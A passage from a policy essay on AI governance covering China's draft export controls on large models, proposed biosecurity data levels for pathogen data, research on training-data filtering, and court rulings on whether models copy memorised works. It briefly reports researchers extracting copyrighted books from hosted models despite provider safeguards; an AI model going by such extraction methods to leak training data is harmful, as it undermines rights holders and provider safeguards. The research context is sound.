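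### Compute, size and rank

The compute condition would affect nobody at first. No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy that cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. But four Chinese models had at least two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

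A model can be very large without much training compute if it uses only a few of its experts for each token. By Alibaba's naming convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. Since only the active parameters count, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and reaching 10^26 would take about 175 trillion tokens. A compute threshold alone would therefore miss the models that Chinese companies build.

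Parameter count is also easier to check than training compute, because an inspector needs only the model file, not the training records. Quantizing a model does not change the number of parameters, so a 4-bit copy of a covered model would still be covered.

But a developer can choose a model's size. ChinaTalk points out that laboratories could build models just under two trillion parameters. They could also shrink a finished model. Removing a fifth of the experts from a model of 2.4 trillion parameters would leave about 1.9 trillion and might reduce its ability only slightly. If the best models keep growing, developers will have to give up more ability to stay under two trillion. Alibaba, for example, announced in September that it planned models with between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

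The ranking condition could catch some models built to stay under the threshold, but it is much vaguer. It refers to evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testers and by large industrial platforms, and ChinaTalk notes that it names none of them. The rankings can concern overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or how often people use a model, so a cheap, mediocre chatbot with a huge number of users might qualify on popularity alone.

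A model's rank can also change while its file stays the same. Suppose a developer sends a model with one trillion parameters to a customer in Brazil when it ranks twelfth on every list, and a month later it rises to ninth on one of them. The first copy needed no licence, but an identical copy for a second Brazilian customer would. If newer models then pushed it down to eleventh, a third copy would again need no licence, although the model's capabilities would not have changed. The rule would cover content in principle, but whether a copy needed a licence would depend on the date it left China.

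Whether a developer needs a licence can also depend on how it launches a model. Outside testers usually rank a model only after they can use it, so if the developer posts the weights on the first day, the model may have no rank at the moment of export. If the developer first offers the same model through an API for three months, the model may reach the top ten, and the developer would then need a licence to publish the weights.

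### Models trained on sensitive data

The draft defines the other kind of large model by its training data, using two categories from China's data law. The Chinese internet regulator defines "important data" broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. "Core data" is a smaller and more sensitive category. The draft would ban exports of large models that were trained on core data and then offered as services, and would require a licence for those trained on important data. Both rules would apply to models of any size.

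A company that trains a model on important data in China and sends only the weights to a foreign customer may still need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The restriction on the data carries over to the weights, which resembles derivative classification in the United States.

Some models trained on important data would be exempt. A developer could use important data freely if the public can lawfully get it. Otherwise, the exemption would require that important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, that the model not substantially improve core research and development in the field concerned or reproduce the important data in its answers, and that the developer take the necessary security measures.

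The percentage allows a lot of important data in a large model. If officials measured it in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include 30 billion tokens of important data, several times the length of the English Wikipedia. The result also depends on how officials treat later training. Suppose a company takes an open model trained on 30 trillion tokens and trains it further on one billion tokens of unpublished geological surveys. The surveys are 0.003 percent of all the training data but 100 percent of what the company added. The condition on research ability is more useful here because it concerns the data's effect on the model, but it is harder for officials to judge.

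### Which copies count as exports

Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it by trade, investment or cooperation. In 2025 lawyers thought this might include letting foreigners call an algorithm remotely, according to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*. The commerce ministry has now told journalists that, for restricted large models, the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Its replies, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), treat installing the model abroad as an export, but not access through an API, an app, a website or online software. BIS had made roughly the same distinction in its cloud opinions.

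The ministry also excluded "lightweight" local deployment on users' devices, an exception that does not fit its test because it puts a copy of a model on a foreign phone or laptop. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that "lightweight" has no definition. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes up 1.2 terabytes, so the ministry presumably had in mind small models that developers make by compressing or distilling large ones. It is unclear how much of the original's ability a small model could keep and still count as lightweight.

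Suppose the draft takes effect as written, and a Chinese company has an unpublished model with 2.4 trillion parameters, trained without sensitive data. The company sells access to the model, then installs it abroad, and finally posts the weights for download.

| Step | What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers query a server in China | Answers | No export |
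| The company installs the model on its own servers in Singapore | Weights | Export, probably with an automatic licence |
| The company installs the model on a foreign firm's cloud | Weights | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| The company posts the weights on a public website | Weights | Export, probably with an automatic licence |
| A foreign firm later installs the posted weights | Nothing new | Outside the rule |

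Customers might not notice the difference between the first three steps, since they could use the same API throughout. National Law Review therefore advises companies to record what moves instead of relying on the label "service". The ministry offered automatic licences for a company's "own cloud" abroad and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves. The boundary between the two kinds of foreign server is also uncertain when, for example, a company rents machines from Amazon in Singapore and keeps the passwords to itself, because it controls the copy without owning the servers.

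The result would be different if the company posted the weights before approaching the foreign cloud firm. The firm could then download them like anyone else, and nobody would need an ordinary licence. A company that wanted to supply one foreign customer might therefore find it easier to publish the weights for everyone, as was also the case under 4E091.

The exclusion for public technology would cover only what the company had published. Its unreleased training code would still need a licence, and so, presumably, would a version of the model that it had trained further in private. Because the technology must already be public, a first release is an export that needs a licence, as National Law Review points out. Kimi K3's published weights are outside the rule, but its successor's would be covered until somebody lawfully released them, or perhaps leaked them.

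The draft excludes AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers "or other means", as translated in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. A thief who posted stolen weights could argue that a torrent counts as "other means". Officials could reply that both listed examples involve people entitled to publish, and that the exclusion was never meant to reward theft. The officials' reading seems better, at least as applied to the thief.

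The ministry's assurance about hosted access covered only restricted models, not those trained on core data. Under the ministry's own test, a foreigner who queries either kind of model on a server in Beijing receives no model technology. But a model trained on state secrets might repeat some of them, and China's separate data rules could apply to those answers regardless of what the catalogue permits.

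### The ministry's reasons

The ministry gave safety as its first reason. AI that writes and alters malicious code could help non-state groups attack infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, so the ministry wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It added that other major economies have export controls, that the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country, and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

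The aim of keeping dangerous abilities from criminals explains the ban on tools for cyberattacks much better than the rule on large models. A criminal group that wants Kimi K3's successor could download it as soon as the developer posted it, and the ministry proposes to make posting easy. A sale to one foreign company, whose identity officials could check, would need an ordinary licence. A rule with that aim would be stricter on posting than on such a sale.

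The rule makes more sense as protection for Chinese companies' technology. ChinaTalk puts the entries on leading models, chips and clusters in this category, while noting that Xi Jinping regards intellectual property as a matter of national security. A private sale or foreign takeover can transfer training code and other methods that an open release does not. The automatic licence could also help with safety later, because it would give officials advance notice of each large release and a procedure they could tighten if a particular model worried them.

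### Registration and the rush to publish

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies before making them, and must also register exports already under way. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration does not require approval, so it gives officials information about an export but does not by itself let them stop it.

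Companies must register if they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let it come under foreign ownership or control. ChinaTalk connects the condition on foreign ownership or control with Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. After a security review, Chinese authorities made the companies undo the deal. Under the new catalogue, officials could treat a similar takeover as an export.

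None of the three triggers clearly covers a developer that posts weights on a public website. The developer keeps its rights and signs no contract with the people who download the file. But an open-source licence permits foreigners to use the technology, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this question may refer to open releases and to code shared within a corporate group. A cautious developer would register, since filing a form is much less trouble than a dispute with the ministry.

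Developers have a reason to publish before the final rules take effect. Weights that are already public when the catalogue takes effect will be outside it, but the same weights released a week later would need a licence. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. A developer might cut short its safety tests to publish in time, which would work against one of the ministry's stated reasons for the rule, safety.

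The strength of this incentive depends on whether automatic licences would really be granted automatically. According to Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, open-source exports could proceed "upon registration", in which case a developer would gain little by rushing. But Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Colville also warned that the rules could delay or prevent Chinese companies' partnerships with global cloud providers.

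Past practice gives companies some reason to worry. For restricted technology, a company normally needs a letter of intent from provincial officials before it signs a contract, and a licence afterwards. Mondaq reported that officials judged each case separately, did not publish their decisions, and rarely received applications for restricted technology. A two-month delay would matter little for a metal-refining method, but a model that was in the top ten when its developer applied might no longer be there when the licence arrived.

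## Pathogen data used to train biological models

China's draft would restrict some models because of their training data. A proposal from February 2026 would apply earlier, by limiting who can get the most dangerous data about viruses.

The proposal concerns biological models, which learn from genetic sequences, proteins and laboratory measurements much as language models learn from text. Researchers use them, for example, to predict how a mutation affects a protein or to design new proteins. The worry is that a model trained on enough data about dangerous viruses could help somebody design a more dangerous one.

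### Five levels of data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). A dataset's level depends on what an AI system could learn from it. BDLs are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels of laboratories that handle live pathogens.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main safeguards |
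|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below (this covers the vast majority of biological data) | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
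| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants worse than known natural strains, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening of users beforehand, a secure environment with further checks |

The secure environment at the top two levels does for data what hosted access does for a model. The data stays on a protected server, approved researchers send their code to it, and only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way, through a system called OpenSAFELY. If someone trains a model on high-risk data inside the environment, Bloomfield and colleagues want the operator to block export of the raw weights.

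The levels are based on content. The rules would apply to all scientists, whereas many earlier US rules on risky research applied only to those with government grants.

Bloomfield and colleagues object that US policy asks scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, a test they consider too vague. But their own definitions share this weakness, because they define each level above BDL-0 by what the data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would replace these definitions with objective rules about particular virus families and types and quantities of data. This could work, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions to the board.

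### New data and old copies

The rules would cover only newly created data. The scientist in charge of a project would assign a level before collecting any data, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The data would have a level as soon as it existed, like "born secret" information in nuclear law, but the scientist could appeal.

Leaving old data unrestricted is practical, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It also makes a file's status depend on its date. If a laboratory published measurements of a virus in 2020, and another laboratory repeated the experiment in 2028 and got the same numbers, the old file would stay unrestricted while the new one might be BDL-3. Restricting the new file would protect nothing, so the board would presumably need an exception for data that repeats what is already public.

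Not all data that predates the rules is public. A laboratory may have an old, unpublished dataset that is as dangerous as a new one. The laboratory could still protect it, but a rule limited to new data would not require that.

The date matters most at BDL-1, because public databases already hold a huge number of viral genomes and a rule on new ones would withhold only the additions. The higher levels mostly concern functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or a mutation does. These are expensive and take expertise to produce, so there is a better chance of controlling them before they spread.

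A watermark might show who leaked restricted data. Different three-letter DNA sequences can encode the same building block of a protein, so a provider can vary the DNA sequence in each recipient's copy without changing the protein. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that current watermarks may not survive editing. Their rules mainly concern the researchers who produce data and the people who apply to use it, so it is less clear what would happen to a stranger who found a leaked copy.

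### Open databases and GISAID

Scientists share genetic sequences under two very different arrangements. Under the first, the main open databases, GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive in Britain and the DNA Data Bank of Japan, exchange records every day, so a sequence sent to one soon has copies in three countries. Their joint policy (INSDC, 2002) makes every record free to use and pass on, and bars the databases from attaching restrictions. Even a record withdrawn because of errors stays permanently accessible to anyone with its reference number. People can download GenBank's files anonymously, according to NCBI's *GenBank Overview*, so nobody has a complete list of who holds them.

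GISAID, a database that began with influenza and later added the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, was the main distributor of recent virus data by 2021, according to *Open Access and Data Sharing of Nucleotide Sequence Data* (2021). Users have to identify themselves and accept a contract before they can download anything. The contract for influenza data lets them pass data only to other registered users (GISAID, 2011). Anyone who breaks it automatically loses the right to use any data except what they contributed. GISAID tells applicants that they may not print its sequences in a publication, send them to an unregistered colleague or put them on a server that outsiders can use.

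The same sequence can therefore be restricted in one database and unrestricted in another. Suppose a laboratory in Ghana sequences a virus and submits the result to both GISAID and GenBank, which it may do because contributors keep their own rights. A student who downloads the sequence from GenBank can post it on a website, but a student who downloads it from GISAID can't email it to an unregistered colleague. If another laboratory gets the identical sequence from one of its own patients, GISAID's agreement does not apply to that copy.

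This overlap is fairly limited. According to GISAID, the average country shares about 90 percent of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID, which implies that about a tenth are also available elsewhere.

GISAID's restriction attaches to each copy of the data. It is meant to protect the laboratories that contribute data, which want credit and a say in how others use their work, rather than to keep data from dangerous people. Anyone who gives their identity and accepts the terms can apply, whatever their scientific credentials. GISAID's recent disputes show how hard it is to enforce a contract over data that users have already downloaded.

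In *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026*, GISAID explained why it had ended four users' special data feeds. One user had promised to build a dashboard showing only summary figures. According to GISAID, the dashboard let visitors download the sequences and records of more than 17 million viruses, and its developer also published an API that gave anonymous access to the data. Another user had shared a feed and its password with people who had never accepted GISAID's terms. This is GISAID's own account, and GISAID acknowledges that critics accuse it of cutting people off without justification.

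In a letter, GISAID (2026) asked the user who had shared the password to confirm that "you and those you provided access to" had deleted everything. GISAID had no contract with these other people for that data, so it had to reach them through the user. Meta had the same difficulty with strangers who downloaded LLaMA, but GISAID, unlike Meta, knew whom to ask first.

### Whether withholding data limits a model

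Controlling data is worthwhile only if models need it. Developers of two biological models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left out data on many viruses because of the risk, and both models did poorly on tasks involving those viruses. This suggests that models need the data, but there was no otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained on all the data for comparison.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for another family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. (Maiwald and one co-author also worked on the BDL proposal.) They trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on a full public database and others on versions without various groups of viral proteins. They then tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations and identify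 which parts of a folded protein touch.

Leaving all viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on viruses and barely affected them on anything else. The researchers measured how closely each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where a score of 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but only 0.071 without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The filter therefore lowered scores on viral proteins more in larger models.

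However, most of the loss came from retroviruses, and some other virus families showed almost no loss on the mutation test. The tests measured prediction, not the ability to do harm.

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Their stricter filter removed any document with two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of related knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. But the test measured factual knowledge, so a low score does not show how much a model could help with practical work.

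Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, without significantly harming its other abilities. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the result may not predict the effect on a much stronger model.

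Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how model size changes the effect of filtering training data, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At the largest size, deleting whole medical documents left the model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Deleting individual medical tokens, wherever they appeared, had the same effect as cutting the computing power by a factor of more than 7,000. Both methods worked better as the models grew. However, the largest of these models was tiny by current standards, and medicine may be easier to separate from biology than the study of dangerous viruses is.

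Results differ on how long the effect lasts. In O'Brien and colleagues' language models, the effect largely survived 10,000 steps of later training on about 300 million tokens related to the missing subject. The safeguards they tested that developers add after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Chen and colleagues did not test later training. In the protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that someone with the withheld data could restore the lost ability at modest cost.

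A developer who filters training data and then publishes the weights is therefore relying on other people not having that data. This is probably the best argument for controlling the data as well as the models. But it applies mainly to data that isn't public yet. The experiments withheld text or sequences, most of which are already public, and no experiment withheld only the functional measurements that define the higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming these measurements matter most, and ask for experiments to test this.

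### Whether anyone can pick out the dangerous data

The year before the BDL proposal, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argued against restricting training data in this way. It said that a neural network's predictions are difficult to trace to particular features of its training data, so it is hard to know in advance which data points to remove to prevent only the harmful predictions. For example, a model should not be able to predict what makes a virus more virulent, but should still be able to predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main option would be to exclude large amounts of data, which would hold back research because the best models learn from all the data available. The report instead recommended that US agencies fund more high-quality public datasets.

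One of Anthropic's results supports the objection. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on example documents written by an AI model, and the best identified harmful ones very accurately. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A classifier can apparently recognise documents that look dangerous without identifying which ones give a model a dangerous ability.

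The BDL authors reply that only a narrow band of data needs protection and most biological data should stay open, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports. The protein experiments give this some support. Proteins from viruses that infect humans made up only 0.11 percent of the database. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing just these proteins increased the error on viral proteins by almost two thirds as much as removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the database. When the researchers removed only some virus families, performance fell mainly on those families.

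The National Academies' example involved two predictions about viruses, one harmful and one useful. An experiment that compares viral proteins with all other proteins can't show whether a filter would block the harmful prediction while preserving the useful one. A model trained on less data about a virus family will probably also be less useful for making vaccines against those viruses.

Restricting access to data does not keep it out of every model. Under the BDL proposal, an approved vaccine researcher could still train a model on BDL-3 data inside a secure environment. The restriction would mainly hinder people who could not get approval or who needed to move their model out of that environment.

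Keeping pathogen data in secure environments could considerably limit its use in training AI. The National Academies describe All of Us, a large US health research programme that lets scientists analyse its data only on its own platform. They can build a model there but can't take it away, and they may not use the data to train outside models. The Academies conclude that the programme may be a poor example for data meant to train AI. Secure environments would also need enough computing power to train large models, which few have, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for it.

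### When a dataset's level changes

Because a BDL depends on what a model could learn, a dataset's level can change even if the data stays the same. Suppose a collection of plain viral sequences is at BDL-1 because models learn only general patterns from it. If a later model can work out from the same sequences how easily a virus spreads, the collection meets the test for BDL-3. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict some viral traits from sequences alone, and accept they would have to revise the levels if models learned enough from such data.

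A dataset's level could also become too high. If models could infer from public sequences what restricted measurements show, the restriction would inconvenience researchers while protecting very little. The ranking condition in China's draft has a similar effect, but a ranking is easy to look up. A dataset's level would depend on experiments that somebody has to pay for, and perhaps on models that a company has not released.

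Bloomfield and colleagues want the Pathogen Data Board to revisit the rules regularly, but they do not say who would notify existing holders of a dataset that its level had risen. How hard it would be to notify them depends on how the data was shared.

If the data is in a secure environment, the operator can change the conditions of access, because nobody outside has a copy. At BDL-1 and BDL-2, researchers may have downloaded copies, but the provider should be able to identify them from its logs. It could then ask them to delete the data or move it somewhere safer, if the original agreement allows this. GISAID's agreement similarly lets it change the terms by notifying users, who accept the new terms if they keep using the data.

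The hardest case is data that starts at BDL-0, where monitoring is optional. If a researcher has put it in GenBank, copies are also in Britain and Japan, under a policy that forbids restrictions and promises permanent access. Anonymous users also have copies. A US board could publish a notice, but it could not contact these users individually, and anyone looking for dangerous data could use the notice to learn which files to keep. Under US rules on classified information, an agency can reclassify something it has properly released only if, among other conditions, officials can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention. By that standard, almost nothing in an open database could move up a level.

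The board could instead require registration for any virus data that could plausibly become dangerous later. This would create a list of people to notify, but it would also place a small burden on many researchers whose data never became dangerous. It still would not help with models trained before the change, because developers may already have published the weights.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, since sharing it quickly can save lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, points out that this exception would be hardest to apply when it was most needed. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a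 pandemic in March. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift restrictions in those weeks, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

Lifting a restriction would also be practically irreversible once researchers had posted the data openly. It might be better to approve many more users during an outbreak than to remove the controls, though requiring approval would be slower than using an open website.

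### From voluntary filtering to rules

So far, much of the control over virus data in AI has come from developers' own choices. OpenAI filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In early 2026 Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the BDL proposal, told Axios that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data was risky, so some developers were making their best guess. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering had endorsed data controls in general, but their endorsement was not binding.

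Others would restrict the finished models instead. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users of riskier tools. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, the framework favours API access for riskier tools, so that developers can monitor use and keep safeguards in place. Restricting access could help even where the training data is already public, provided the developer has not released the weights. The blog's author, who sits on academic promotion committees, doubts that university laboratories will readily adopt such limits, because those committees reward open code and open weights.

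A research funder could introduce data rules faster than Congress. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the US National Institutes of Health could issue a first version, as it did for genetic engineering in the 1970s. It could make compliance a condition of its grants, but the rules would then not cover companies that take no federal money or most laboratories abroad.

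## Whether a trained model is a copy of its training data

Controls on pathogen data would not cover a model already trained on the data unless the restriction carried over to the weights. Restrictions can carry over under derivative classification, for models trained on secret documents, and under China's draft, for models trained on "important data". Courts and regulators have examined the question most closely in copyright and personal data disputes, where much depends on how much of the data remains in the model.

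### How much a model memorises

A model cannot store all of its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is some 400 times the size of the model's 140-gigabyte weights file. But a novel takes up less than a megabyte, so the file is large enough to hold a great many novels.

Researchers usually measure memorisation by extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. A short match proves little, because a good model may produce a common phrase by chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, so these measurements tend to be too low.

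Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. A model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50).

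The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent probability of generating it. To check this threshold, they tested a novel published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability less than a trillionth of that threshold.

The table shows how much of each of two novels is in passages that a model would complete correctly at least 1 percent of the time. All three models' training data included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that contains both novels.

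| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

A low average rate of memorisation is very weak evidence about whether a model has memorised a particular work. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages in Books3 on average. It had memorised little of most of the 200 books examined, including *Sandman Slim*, but nearly all of *1984*. Given just the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

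Hosted models also memorise books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in 2025 that recovered between 4 and 96 percent of *Harry Potter* from each of four hosted models, despite the providers' safeguards.

Some larger claims are less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, reports that models can reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book after further training on other books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, collected from generated text about 100 times as long as the book. The paper also reports some genuine matches hundreds of words long, but these don't show that a model has memorised most of a book.

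### Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on millions of pictures from the internet, including many from Getty Images' photo library. Getty sued in London, mainly claiming that Stability had copied its photographs during training, but British copyright law covers only copying in the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that the training took place on servers abroad, and Getty dropped the claim. It also dropped a claim about the model's outputs after Stability agreed to block certain prompts.

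Getty's remaining claim was about imports. Under British law, an imported article can be an "infringing copy" if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability had to copy its photographs to make the weights, so the weights were an infringing copy whether or not any photograph remained in them. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored the photographs.

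In her ruling of 4 November 2025, the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article", according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI*. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that she also accepted that Stability had imported the weights by offering them for download in Britain, where people then downloaded them.

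Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some time. Training on Getty's photographs had changed the weights, but she said the model did not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)" (quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*).

Getty had not claimed that the model stored its photographs, so Smith did not have to decide how much memorisation would make a model a copy. A publisher suing over Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter* could accept her test and argue that the model meets it.

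In December, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point novel and one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (High Court of England and Wales, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in Britain because of how its developer made it, even if nobody could recover a photograph from it. Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

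### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after Smith's ruling, a Munich court ruled differently on song lyrics. GEMA, which manages German songwriters' rights, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs. Users who asked ChatGPT for the lyrics got large parts of them word for word, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

OpenAI argued that its models contain only statistical relationships, and that an answer depends on the user's prompt and chance. The Munich court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the songs. It held that the models reproduced the lyrics in the legal sense, even though they stored no line of text as such. The probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100 percent, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

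OpenAI also relied on Germany's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to prepare training data, but held that it did not cover a song that remains in the finished model, because that copy no longer serves any analysis.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. If the weights contain the lyrics, OpenAI would break this order by storing the weights on a server in Frankfurt, but not by storing them on one in Virginia. It would still have to keep the lyrics out of answers to German users, because the court treated answers containing the lyrics as separate infringements.

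OpenAI has appealed, arguing that the ruling misunderstands how models work because models do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The higher court in Munich does not appear to have decided the appeal.

In July 2026 the same panel of the Munich court ruled against Suno, a music generator, over six songs, including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that GEMA prompted Suno with the title, the style and the original lyrics, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court again found that the model itself contained reproductions. The ruling was not yet final, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Gericht* (2026). Because the same panel decided both cases, the second ruling is weak evidence of what other German courts will do.

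### Whether memorisation is copying

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts considered whether the model contained the work, but GEMA had evidence in Munich that it did, while Getty did not claim this in London. The rulings differ more in how they describe what a model learns. Smith, the London judge, distinguished learned patterns from stored works, while the Munich court treated a pattern precise enough to regenerate a song as a stored work.

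*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Munich approach is a mistake. It holds that a successful extraction shows that a model contains information about a work, but not that it contains a copy. The paper compares extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes effort and prior knowledge. It notes that the person testing a model usually supplies part of the work in the prompt.

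This objection is fairly strong for works that are hard to extract. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. How much of the novel seems to be "in" the model therefore depends on how much of it the tester already has. The objection is weak for *Harry Potter*, since somebody who supplies a few words and gets back 304 pages has not supplied the book.

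American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. The US Copyright Office thinks it can. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) think courts applying current law will most likely hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper do not consider this a satisfying policy.

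It is unclear whether a court would take a provider's filters into account when judging how easily training data can be extracted from a model. If it did, the same weights might count as a copy on Hugging Face but not on the provider's server. Zhang and Henderson suggested something similar for models that reveal nuclear secrets.

The consequences would be worst for open-weight models, because every download would make another copy of the memorised books. Cooper and colleagues suppose that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, which would mean a million potentially infringing copies of *Harry Potter*. Meta could still argue that the copying is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If Meta lost, a court could order it to destroy its copies of the model, but people who had downloaded the model would still have theirs.

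### Purchased and pirated books

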